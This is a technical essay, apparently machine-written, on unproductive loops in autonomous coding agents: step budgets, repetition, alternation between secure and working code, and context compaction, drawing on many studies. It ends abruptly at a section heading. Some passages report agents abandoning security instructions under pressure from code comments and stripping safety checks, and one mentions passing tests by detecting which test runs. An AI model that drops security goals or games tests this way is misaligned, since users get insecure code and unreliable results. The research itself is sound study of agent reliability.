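# Loops in autonomous coding agents: alternation between competing goals, detection and early intervention

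## Coding agents, budgets and the kinds of unproductive loop

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps to finish a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", so looping is how these programs work.

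A coding agent's loop becomes unproductive when it stops bringing the agent closer to finishing its task, even though the log still looks like ordinary work. An agent told to close a security hole may break a feature in the process, reopen the hole to restore the feature, and keep alternating between the two until its budget of steps or money runs out. Agents also reread files that have not changed, or try one idea after another while the same tests keep failing.

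### The agent cycle

The model itself produces only text. A second program around it, the harness, carries out its tool calls, keeps its history and enforces limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
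3. The harness executes the call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The cycle ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. That message is often less important than the edited code on the machine, which is usually what the user wanted.

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of reasoning, actions and results. Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit describes a short run in which the model is asked to fix the failing tests in a file called `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence, and the run ends.

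Nothing in this basic cycle compares one turn's result with the previous one's. The harness runs until the model stops making tool calls, whether or not the tests pass. The prompt grows with every step, and a long run can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Harnesses therefore compact the history by replacing older steps with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. The agent could then lose an instruction such as "do not remove the security check".

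### Budgets, and what remains when one runs out

A budget is the limit on steps, revisions, tokens, time or money after which the harness ends a run. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that runs have budgets because a model can get "stuck" on a task it has no realistic prospect of completing.

The units used to measure an agent's budget are easy to confuse. A step, or turn, is one response from the model, together with any tool calls in it. A revision is one change to the code followed by a check of the result, and it may take many steps. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. Providers charge by the token, so token budgets and money budgets are closely related. A time limit can count all elapsed time or only the time the agent spends working, excluding waits for an overloaded server.

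Limits on coding agents vary widely. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Gandhi, Xie and colleagues limited their agents to 150 steps, $6 and 60 seconds per command. A support reply on the forum of the code editor Cursor mentions a limit of 25 tool calls. According to Docker's *Budget* page, runs have no budget by default. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed loops without an effective bound in 47 of 6,549 agent projects.

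What the user has when a run reaches its limit depends on the harness. With Anthropic's kit, the run returns an error and no final answer, though the user can resume the session later. (A cap of two turns in the `auth.ts` example would have stopped the agent just before its edit.) SWE-agent, an early research harness, submits whatever edits exist when the money runs out. The harness in *ExecCritic* (2026) limits the number of revisions and submits the latest candidate when they run out. In the setup of Gandhi and colleagues, any work the agent hasn't submitted by the limit is lost. Without outside help, the model GLM-4.7-Flash submitted something in only 36% of its runs, compared with 99% for o3-mini. UK AISI's software scores whatever exists at the limit, "nearly always" as incorrect.

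When an agent alternates between secure code and working code, submitting its latest candidate is close to choosing at random, because the user gets whichever property the last revision happened to favour. An earlier revision may be better.

A tight token budget can also stop an agent from solving tasks it would otherwise solve. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) gave an open 30-billion-parameter model 136 small program-repair tasks, four times each. With only a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, the model solved the task in 73.5% of runs. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for roughly two attempts, it did so in 53.5%. The cap also cut the tokens spent per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. A quarter of the runs without this cap reached the ceiling, and the published averages imply that they consumed most of the tokens. No single cap will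 suit every run, because token use varies widely even on the same task. Nabi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which one run took up to thirty times as many tokens as another.

Raising the limit helps only up to a point. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents repair security flaws, gave three of the best agents up to $25 per task and saved their patches every $5. The share of solved tasks rose a little and then flattened. None of the three hit the cap on more than 1.4% of tasks, so most of the failed runs ended for some reason other than money. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, where agents write whole software libraries, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did steadily better as its limit rose from 50 to 200 rounds, and barely better beyond that. A tight cap therefore stops runs that would have succeeded, but a loose one mostly prolongs runs that will fail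 anyway. Distinguishing between these runs requires looking at what the agent is doing with its steps.

### Repetition, goal alternation and stagnation

Suppose an agent must repair a web application that saves uploaded files. A file name such as `../config` currently lets an attacker write outside the upload folder. The agent can get stuck in at least three kinds of unproductive loop on this task.

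Repetition means that the agent makes a tool call it has made before and gets the same result:

- Step 8 opens `upload.py`, and the harness returns its 80 lines.
- Step 11 opens `upload.py` again, and the harness returns the same 80 lines.

The definition follows *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which compares each call and its result with every earlier pair in the run, ignoring formatting differences. In one of the paper's runs, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid issued the same search three times. It got the same coordinates each time because it had not marked the server it found as visited.

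The condition on the result matters here. An agent that runs the test suite after every edit keeps making the same call, but a new output makes the step worthwhile. A borderline case is an edit that leaves the test output unchanged. The rule then counts the second test run as repetition, although the agent has just learned that the edit did not help.

Gandhi and colleagues use a cruder measure, which counts any command repeated in three consecutive steps, whatever the result. The rate varied widely between models. Such a streak appeared in 98.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's unaided runs and in none of o3-mini's.

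Goal alternation means that successive revisions satisfy one goal by breaking another, and then the reverse:

- Revision 3 rejects any file name with a slash in it. The attack fails, and so do legitimate uploads into subfolders.
- Revision 4 accepts slashes again. Subfolder uploads work, and so does the attack.

Revision 5 then brings the rejection back. The pattern is easy to see if we record an outcome pair after each revision, showing whether the functional tests pass and whether the security tests pass. Here the pairs are fail/pass, pass/fail, fail/pass. In a Cursor forum post, *Detect Composer Agent tailspin / churn*, a user describes the general pattern, complaining of an agent "changing code, running tests, change code back ad infinitum", but does not mention which goals were in conflict.

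A rule that looks for exact repetition can miss this. If the agent writes the slash check a little differently each time, no edit repeats exactly, and each test run gives a different result from the one before.

Stagnation means that the agent takes new steps but its best result so far does not improve:

- Revision 6 rewrites the code that parses file paths, and 41 of 50 tests pass, as before.
- Revision 7 replaces that code with a ready-made library, and 41 of 50 tests pass.

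The categories overlap. A run in goal alternation usually stagnates too, because its best result never meets more than one of the two goals. Goal alternation still deserves its own name because the agent has found two partial solutions and keeps discarding one to get the other, whereas an agent that merely stagnates may have found nothing that works.

### Telling a loop from productive iteration

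Productive iteration also goes round and round. The test is whether a cycle yields new information or a better result.

Errors and retries do not by themselves show that a run is failing. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, found at least one error in 71% of the runs that eventually succeeded. Even true repetition occurs in successful runs, so *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) treats it as a sign that an agent may need help, not as proof that it has failed.

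The number of steps is also a poor guide. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, each agent received a long specification and an empty folder and had to write a complete Python library, which was checked against the original project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 182 turns on average and passed 39.9% of the tests, while Kimi K2 took 275 and passed 22.7%. Both models date from 2025 and later ones perform much better, but the figures still show no simple link between effort and result.

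Ding and colleagues looked at which tool calls tended to follow which, and they describe three patterns. Strong models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, alternated between editing a file and running the tests, so each change was checked immediately. Weaker models often fell into what the researchers call the navigation trap, listing folders and reading files but hardly editing anything. Some models edited blindly, making one change after another without testing, and their errors piled up until they were hard to untangle. The harness also affects looping. The researchers had to run Gemini 3 Pro in a different harness because it kept getting caught in loops in the one they used for the other models.

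A healthy edit-and-test cycle is hard to distinguish from goal alternation because both produce the same sequence of tool calls. Only the test results separate them, and comparing two neighbouring results is not enough. If revision 4 breaks what revision 3 fixed, the agent has learned that the two goals conflict, but it learns nothing more when revision 6 breaks what revision 5 fixed in the same way. A detector therefore has to check whether the agent has learned anything new over the whole cycle, rather than at each step.

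Some current tools could miss goal alternation. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, has a second model judge whether an agent is stuck, and its instructions list the signs of real progress as "changing failures, narrowing the problem, exploring new hypotheses". In goal alternation the failures change at every revision, so a judge that followed the wording closely might well let the run continue.

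People also put agents in loops on purpose. Willison recommends this for problems that have clear success criteria and are likely to take tedious trial and error, such as speeding up a database query or shrinking a software container, and he stresses the value of a good test suite. For one experiment on paid cloud servers, he gave the agent an account with a $5 limit. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met" and suggests adding a cap in plain words, such as "stop after 5 tries". *Loop Engineering* (2026), a separate research paper, searched code repositories for agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event.

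Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, distinguishes the loop inside every agent from an outer loop, in which the harness restarts the agent or sends it another message after the model has marked the job as done. The outer loop removes one of the natural ends of a run, so it needs its own stopping rule. In Ronacher's experience, such loops work very well for porting code to another language, for performance experiments and for research. He is much less happy with them for code that has to last, because each pass tends to add another small defence against some local failure, and the program looks sturdier while becoming harder to understand. This is one programmer's judgment, but it exposes a limit of the test above, because a cycle can improve every measured result and still make the code worse.

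*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) reports unproductive loops in about 5% of deployed coding-agent runs at Meta, counting repeated calls, failed repairs and endless edits together. Published counts rarely separate alternation between goals from other kinds of loop. Counts of repeated steps cannot be used to measure it either, because the method in *Stop Going in Circles* may count one cycle that alternates between two actions as two separate loops.

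## How safer code and working code come to undo each other

Each outcome pair lists the functional result first and the security result second. Pass/fail means the code works but has a security hole, and fail/pass means it is safe but broken. The security tests attack the program and pass when the attack fails.

The pair is a coarse measure. A revision that raises the number of functional tests passed from 10 to 49 out of 50 still counts as a fail, so an agent can make progress while its pair stays the same.

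### The file-download example

The conflict over slashes in file uploads can also arise with downloads. Suppose a web application keeps its files in `/srv/files`, and its `download` function takes a file name from the user and returns the file's contents. The functional test passes if `download` returns `reports/june.pdf`, a file in a subfolder. The security test passes if `download` refuses `../config`, which is outside `/srv/files` because the two dots mean "one folder up". Allowing such a request is a flaw called path traversal.

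The agent's draft attaches the requested name to the folder name and opens whatever file that gives. Both requests succeed, so the outcome pair is pass/fail. The run then continues like this:

- Revision 1 rejects every name that contains a slash, so the function refuses both requests. The pair is fail/pass.
- Revision 2 removes the check, and both requests succeed again. The pair is pass/fail.
- Revision 3 restores the check, which brings back fail/pass.

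A patch that passes both tests takes only a few lines. Revisions 1 and 3 looked at the spelling of the name, and the patch has to look at the location of the file instead:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/srv/files").resolve()

def download(name):
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return path.read_bytes()
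```

`resolve()` follows every `..` in the path to find the file's true location. `reports/june.pdf` becomes `/srv/files/reports/june.pdf`, which is inside the folder. `../config` becomes `/srv/config`, which is outside, so the function raises an error. This code passes both the functionality and security tests.

### When no patch can pass both tests

A small change to the specification can make the two tests incompatible. If some old web pages link to `../shared/logo.png` and the product's owner wants those links to keep working, a developer might add that request to the functional test. The security test still requires the function to refuse every file outside `/srv/files`, and its list of attacks includes `../shared/logo.png`. The same call then has to both return the file and refuse to return it, which no patch can do without cheating by detecting which test is running.

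| Version of the code | Original specification | Changed specification |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with no check | pass/fail | pass/fail |
| Revision 1: reject every slash | fail/pass | fail/pass |
| Revision 2: remove the check | pass/fail | pass/fail |
| Revision 3: reject every slash again | fail/pass | fail/pass |
| Resolve the path, then check the folder | pass/pass | fail/pass |

The first four rows are the same under both specifications, so after three revisions, someone who sees only the outcome pairs cannot tell whether a good patch exists. The difference appears when the agent tries the careful patch, or when someone compares the two tests and notices that one input has opposite expected results. Comparing the tests uses no revisions, but it works only if both expectations are written down, and in a real project one of them may be known only to a colleague.

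When both goals can be met, it helps to accept only revisions that protect both. If the goals contradict each other, a person has to choose which one takes priority.

### The chance of using up ten revisions

Let *p* be the chance that a single revision satisfies both goals. If *p* stays the same throughout the run and revisions are independent, the chance that *n* revisions all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are invented for illustration.

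| Chance *p* per revision | Ten revisions all fail | Twenty revisions all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 36% |
| 0 (contradictory goals) | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the budget nearly guarantees success in the first row, helps a good deal in the second, and wastes money in the third, but the agent's user doesn't know which row applies. If all three are equally likely before the run starts, the chance that the goals are contradictory rises from 33% to 42% after three failed revisions. After ten it is 59%, so treating ten failures as proof of a contradiction would still be wrong about four times in ten.

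Real revisions are not independent, since *p* rises if the agent learns from its failures. But *p* is zero if the agent only ever chooses between rejecting slashes and allowing them, even under the original specification, where a good patch exists. So *p* depends on the model and the information the harness gives it, as well as on the task, and several things can push it towards zero.

### Feedback that names only the current failure

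In the example, the harness reports after the draft that the security test failed because the function returned `../config`. Rejecting slashes is an obvious fix. After revision 1, the harness reports that the function rejected `reports/june.pdf`, and the obvious fix is to delete the line that rejected it. Each fix is a sensible response to the latest message, but the second message doesn't mention the attack that this line was blocking.

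An agent with its full history could look back and find the attack, but if the harness has compacted that history, the attack may no longer be in it.

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked a model to find and fix bugs in the same program. They deliberately removed the history, so the model saw only the current code, without earlier versions or test results. They tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 40 submitted solutions to each of 20 programming-contest problems.

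This setup makes endless loops easy to explain. Write *C*ₙ for the code after round *n*, and *f* for the model together with its fixed prompt. Then

*C*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*C*ₙ).

In one set of experiments, the model always chose its most likely next token, so the same code always led to the same edit. If the code after round 5 is identical to the code after round 3, round 6 must produce the same code as round 4, and the loop never ends. The model eventually stopped changing some programs. With others, it kept adding and removing the same changes, including in cycles of length two that switched between a correct program and an incorrect one.

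The models broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired incorrect ones in 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, randomness and starting point. In runs where Gemini started from correct programs and made one small edit per round, the next edit broke a correct program 29.3% of the time and repaired an incorrect one 6.2% of the time. Both models repeatedly identified bugs that did not exist. In Qwen, the researchers located an internal signal that tracks whether the model treats the code as buggy. Turning the signal down stopped all edits, which preserved every correct program but left every incorrect one unrepaired.

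An ordinary coding agent can run tests and would often learn from them that it should stop, so these numbers overstate the danger for most users. Wang-Lin and colleagues do name some realistic cases, such as when a user approves every change without looking or a project's history no longer fits in the context window.

Even when tools check the code, the feedback can be one-sided. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied models that write configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers, storage and access rights. Terraform's validator checks each version for invalid code, and the scanner Checkov checks it for broken security rules. The model receives a summary of the errors and tries again, up to five times. The summary leaves out the rules that the previous version already satisfied, so the model can break one of them without knowing that it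 mattered. Agyekum and Santos suggest adding a warning when a rule that used to pass now fails, but they have not tested this.

A second attempt seems to help when the harness checks both goals. For *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) built the same course-management website in PHP, JavaScript and Python. At the start, the three versions together passed all 37 functional tests and failed all 26 security tests. For each failing security test, ChatGPT-5 or GLM-5 had to explain the flaw and write a small patch. The harness then reran that security test and all the functional tests. If any of these tests failed, the model got one more attempt, with the first attempt's results in its prompt.

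The measure of success was the share of security flaws that a model repaired without breaking any functional test:

| Model and language | One round | Up to two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5, Python | 0% | 57% |
| ChatGPT-5, JavaScript | 54% | 77% |
| ChatGPT-5, PHP | 17% | 50% |
| GLM-5, Python | 43% | 86% |
| GLM-5, JavaScript | 23% | 69% |
| GLM-5, PHP | 33% | 83% |

In total, there were 16 successes out of 52 with one round and 37 with two. No functional regressions occurred with one round, while with two rounds, three of the six combinations broke one functional test each. The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because the second attempt could also include source files that the first had lacked. The instructions required the smallest possible change and allowed edits only to named files, which probably limited regressions.

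### Fixes that are too broad

Rejecting every slash stops the attack but also blocks many harmless inputs. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026), a second study with the same kind of website, similarly found that some repairs fixed the vulnerability but broke a feature, often because they restricted the program's behaviour "too aggressively" or changed an interface that other code relied on.

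This time the model had up to four rounds, and Cheng published the results after each one. They are close to a record of outcome pairs. ChatGPT-5 had the most trouble with the PHP version:

| Part of the PHP website | Functional tests passed after rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Did the attacks still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole website | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Only after round 1 |
| Posts and comments | 0%, 0%, 66%, 66% | No |
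| Assignments and uploads | 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% | No |
| Quizzes | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | No |

All four cases began with working but insecure code. The model made the code secure but broke it, then spent the remaining rounds trying to get it working again. It fully succeeded only with assignments and uploads. In the example's terms, these runs went from pass/fail to fail/pass and mostly stayed there. None of them went back to insecure code, and across all the whole-website and single-module cases in the study, neither result ever got worse from one round to the next. The prompts included earlier reports and patches where these existed, which might explain why the model didn't undo its security fix, but the study has no comparison without that history.

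Narrower tasks went much better. When ChatGPT-5 had to repair one known flaw in a few relevant files, it fixed 17 of 20 flaws in the first round and the other three by the third. It also received the attack itself, so the smaller scope is not the only possible reason. ChatGPT-5 repaired a path traversal flaw in the JavaScript website's upload module in one round and kept every functional test passing. An agent that gets stuck in practice is probably facing something harder than the example above.

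Agyekum and Santos also connect lost security to large changes. They studied 5,968 repair histories, each following one of 458 Terraform tasks under one combination of prompt and settings. They define a regression as code passing a security rule in one version and failing it in the next. At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of the histories under a loose definition and in 3.3% under a strict one.

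The gap arises because one rule can apply to several parts of a configuration. Suppose a rule about encryption passes for one storage folder and fails for another, and the next version gives the same result. The loose definition counts this as a regression, since the rule passed somewhere before and fails somewhere now. The strict definition requires the rule to pass everywhere in the first version and fail everywhere in the second. This avoids the false count but misses a change that removes encryption from only one of two folders. The true rate presumably lies between the two.

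Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps, though harder tasks might lead to both larger changes and more regressions. The researchers attribute 79% of the regressing steps to restructuring, in which the model adds, removes or renames whole blocks to fix some other error and loses security settings as a result. That share may be too high, because an automatic rule assigned the causes and nobody checked its output by hand. The rule labelled a step as restructuring whenever a type of block appeared or disappeared, even if the model had also deleted a security setting directly.

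Wang-Lin and colleagues found many more cycles when the model made one small edit per round than when it rewrote the whole file. One explanation they offer is that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a small edit may need another edit later to compensate for it. Their programs were typically about 40 lines long, which a model can easily rewrite at once, so I don't expect the result to carry over to a large web application. It does show that small edits alone don't prevent loops.

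### Contradictory instructions and unequal weight

An agent can receive contradictory instructions by accident. The user's standing instructions may require one thing while someone else has left a comment in the code arguing for the opposite. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) built such conflicts deliberately in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* to see which instructions agents would follow.

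In each run, an agent received 12 programming requests in random order, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. The study covered three pairs of values:

- **Usefulness and privacy:** whether to export users' records in full or to anonymise them.
- **Convenience and security:** whether to write passwords directly into the code.
- **Efficiency and security:** whether to trust a saved login or to check it again before sensitive operations.

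In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against the instruction. Some were friendly tips from a colleague, and others were stern notices about legal compliance. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, with ten runs per experiment. They then searched the resulting code for text patterns that showed whether the agent had followed the instruction.

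Agents broke instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that supported them. The clearest case was GPT-5 mini, which was told to save time by trusting the saved login. Under pressure from the comments, it went from never breaking this instruction to breaking it in every run by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the instruction was reversed. But Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction about saved logins, and Grok drifted away from privacy in response to complaints in the comments that anonymised data was less useful.

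These results show drift in one direction. Each request was for new code, so the agents had no reason to undo their earlier choices. In the file-download example, an agent with the same leanings would probably settle on fail/pass and keep rejecting slashes, whatever the product's owner wanted.

The wording of a prompt can also make insecure code more likely. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten short C and Java programs in which neither scanning tools nor experts had found a flaw. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, feeding each new version into the next round without human correction. They did this with each of four kinds of prompt, which gave 400 samples.

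The paper reports 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Since the programs started with no known flaws, that percentage must use some later round as its baseline, and the counts per program are easier to interpret. Programs had 2.1 vulnerabilities on average after the first round, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7, and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The total varied with the prompt:

| What the prompt asked for | Distinct vulnerabilities |
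|---|---|
| New features | 158 |
| Better performance | 124 |
| Unspecified improvements | 67 |
| Better security | 38 |

In one series of prompts about performance, GPT-4o removed a memory safety check in the first round because the check took time to run. Prompts about security worked best, but the model still introduced flaws in response to them, for example by replacing a standard encryption library with its own code. Only 27% of the rounds with these prompts made the program safer overall.

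GPT-4o is an old model, and developers usually review at least some of the code they accept. The study is also another case of one-way drift, because each series repeated the same kind of request ten times and no request pushed the code back the other way. The code might well have alternated if the requests had alternated between speed and safety, but the researchers did not test this.

An agent that gives the two goals unequal weight therefore tends to settle on the wrong one. It is more likely to alternate between them when the weights shift with each message, so that whichever test failed last seems the most important.

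### How often full cycles occur

A full cycle between working and safe code needs at least three outcome pairs, such as pass/fail, fail/pass and pass/fail again. None of the studies above counts such cycles, but two observe something similar.

Agyekum and Santos report that 28.5% of their repair histories contained an oscillating security rule, meaning one that passed, failed and passed again, or did the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. Both sequences include a change from pass to fail, which is how the study defines a regression, yet even under the loose definition, only 13.8% of the histories contained one. Similarly, one rule about access permissions supposedly oscillated in 925 histories but regressed only 298 times in the whole dataset.

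The two counts may handle missing data differently. Counting a regression requires scanner results for two neighbouring versions, and the scanner produces none for invalid code. A rule that passes for one part of a configuration and fails for another might also be counted as an oscillation when nothing has changed. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, so the 28.5% figure is not a safe estimate of how often repairs go back and forth.

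Their count of recoveries is more useful because it captures rules that passed, failed and then passed again. Of the 2,639 regressions under the loose definition, 967 (36.6%) later returned to passing. Under the strict definition, 44% of 282 did, or about 124. Most of these were probably harmless, since four in five of the 967 recovered in the next round, and a rule that keeps passing after it recovers is not in a loop.

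All of these rules concern security, so the study cannot show an agent trading security for function. The three rules that oscillated most dealt with access permissions. The researchers suspect the model was switching between versions that satisfied different subsets of those rules. If so, agents can also alternate between two security goals, and a single pass or fail result for the whole set of security tests would hide that alternation.

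Wang-Lin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of endless cycles, because their models returned to exactly the same code. Those cycles involved only correctness, and the models had no memory or test results.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) proposes a measure based on the code itself. It counts the elements, such as functions, that are present after one turn, absent after a later one and present again after that. In the file-download example, a separate function for the slash check would meet this condition at revision 3. Each element counts only once, so a check that returns five times adds no more than one that returns once. The measure would also miss the alternation if the agent rewrote the check each time in a form that the tool did not recognise as the same element. Because the measure does not use test results, it cannot distinguish an agent stuck in a loop from one that deleted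 something by mistake and then restored it.

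## Why agents repeat steps they have already taken

The models that Wang-Lin and colleagues tested had no memory of earlier rounds and, unsurprisingly, some of them looped. Ordinary coding agents keep a history but still redo work. The most detailed evidence on why comes from the DeLoop study by Chen and colleagues at Google and three universities. They measured repetition, varied what the agent could remember, and then trained it to repeat itself less.

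### How the rule for repeats works

Their rule is the one given earlier for repetition: it flags a call that has already returned the same result in the same run. In the file-download example, it would work like this:

| Step | Call | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `download.py` | Code without a check | No |
| 2 | Run the tests | Security test fails | No |
| 3 | Edit `download.py` to reject slashes | Saved | No |
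| 4 | Run the tests | Functional test fails | No |
| 5 | Read `download.py` | Code with the check | No |
| 6 | Read `download.py` | Code with the check | Yes |

Steps 4 and 5 reuse earlier calls, but the edit has changed the results. Only step 6 tells the agent nothing new.

A run counts as looping if it contains at least one flagged step. This is a low threshold, since a run with one unnecessary read counts the same as a run with twenty.

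Most of the experiments used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent solves by calling small functions, such as a search over a grid, rather than by editing a codebase. The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What summaries remove

To simulate a full context window, the harness compacted the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and Qwen3-8B summarised everything in between. The model looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history, 57.3% with summaries, and 64.7% when the limit was lowered to 2,048 tokens.

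Chen and colleagues then tested whether the missing record caused the repetition. They took 300 moments from runs with summaries and prepared two versions of the history for each, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without them. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record present and in 48.8% with it removed.

This makes sense if the model picks whatever step seems reasonable given the text in its context. A search that was a good idea at step 5 still seems like a good idea at step 12 if nothing shows that it has already been done. A related test covered 150 points where the agent had looped. Immediately after the first call, the model repeated it 4.9% of the time. At the point where the loop occurred, with the record of the first call still in context but more history after it, the model repeated the call 16.5% of the time.

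Larger models showed the same effect. Summaries raised the loop rate from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with a rate of about 44% with or without summaries.

These figures probably overstate how much of the repetition is a mistake, because the rule compares each step with the whole run, including parts the agent can no longer see. If a summary has left out a file's contents, rereading the file may be the agent's best option, but the rule still flags it.

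In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a method designed to allow such rereading. It deletes long results from the history but keeps a short form of each recent call, so the agent can repeat the call if it needs the contents. They argue that a mostly correct summary can be worse than deletion, because the model relies on the summary as if it were complete and never rereads the file. On command-line tasks with a 16,000-token limit, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with their method and 55.5% with summaries.

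Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, isolated the effect of individual summaries. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where they could always look up lost information again. At 590 points where the harness wrote a summary, the researchers restored the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the latest history intact or the summary. The summary raised the rate of failed actions by about 11 percentage points on the first action. Extra repeats were rare at first and became more common from the second action on. Apparently the agent first fails because it lacks information the summary left out, then repeats earlier steps to find it.

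Most summaries add only a few steps to a run, but a small number make it much less likely to succeed. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 197 summaries in the same way, but let each continuation run to the end. The summary lengthened the rest of the run in 151 cases, though by more than five steps in only 12. In 11 cases, it cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

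Better summaries recover some of the loss. In the AppWorld study with 590 summaries, Min and colleagues had a model rewrite the summarising instructions, using examples of summaries that had led to more or fewer failed and repeated actions. Success rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% for an agent that kept its full history. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to decide when to summarise and what to keep. Its success rate was 9.2 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from Python projects.

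### Repeats with the record in view

When nothing was removed from the context, 29.0% of runs still looped, so lost history cannot explain those loops. With summaries, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context. In another 32.1%, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Summaries therefore seem to add a second kind of repetition to the kind that occurs without them.

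Explicit records of past actions did little to reduce either kind. Chen and colleagues tried three types of summary, and the loop rate was 52.0% with a trace of every executed call, 54.0% with a warning about past actions and 62.7% with a ledger of what the agent had tried. The ledger did worse than an ordinary summary.

One possible reason is that a long history gives the model a pattern to copy. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models writing a new response attend strongly to the corresponding positions in their own earlier responses, which the paper calls conversational inertia. Across eight environments, including mazes, games and a simulated shop, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 68.9 when the harness periodically cleared all but the latest exchange.

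The attention pattern only correlates with copying, however, and clearing history does not always prevent loops. In CodeGym, cutting off older messages raised the loop rate to 65.3%. An agent may imitate its earlier steps when it has a long history, but it needs enough history to know which steps it has already taken.

Explicit records look more promising in results from real coding tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State*, ran agents on SWE-bench Verified with a harness that never compacts the history. MiniMax M2.5 still reread unchanged sections of files 5,840 times, nearly 12 times per task, and GPT-5 mini did so 1,875 times.

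The Ledger system adds a short list to the end of each prompt, showing which files the agent has read and whether later edits might have made what it read out of date. Edits can also make old test reports out of date. The list alone raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.0% and MiniMax M2.5's from 75.8% to 77.0%. It also cut MiniMax M2.5's model calls by about 30%.

It isn't clear why a record helped here and not in CodeGym. These models are much stronger than Qwen3-8B, and Ledger also shows them whether the old information still holds. Wang and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so the smaller gain in particular could be partly luck.

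### Do loops cause failure?

Looping runs fail more often. Chen and colleagues report this for all six models they compared, each working with summaries:

| Model | Failure rate of looping runs | Failure rate of loop-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

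Repeats waste steps, so they could well cause some of these failures. But a hard task can cause both a loop and a failure. An agent that can't work out how to proceed takes more steps, which gives it more chances to repeat one. For Qwen3-8B with summaries, repeats made up 4% of the first five steps and 43% of steps 16 to 20. The gap between 48% and 12% may therefore partly reflect which tasks were hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

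An experiment with an older model in a different setting hints that loops cause failures. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had GPT-4o try to solve a simulated mechanical puzzle and sometimes gave it a false report of what its last action had done. With 40% false reports, the success rate was nearly three times the original 23%, and the model repeated sequences of actions less often. False information is unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning, so a plausible explanation is that it interrupted the loops. However, the experiment changed the reports rather than the loops themselves, so it can't establish that the loops caused the failures.

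### Training on the agent's own recoveries

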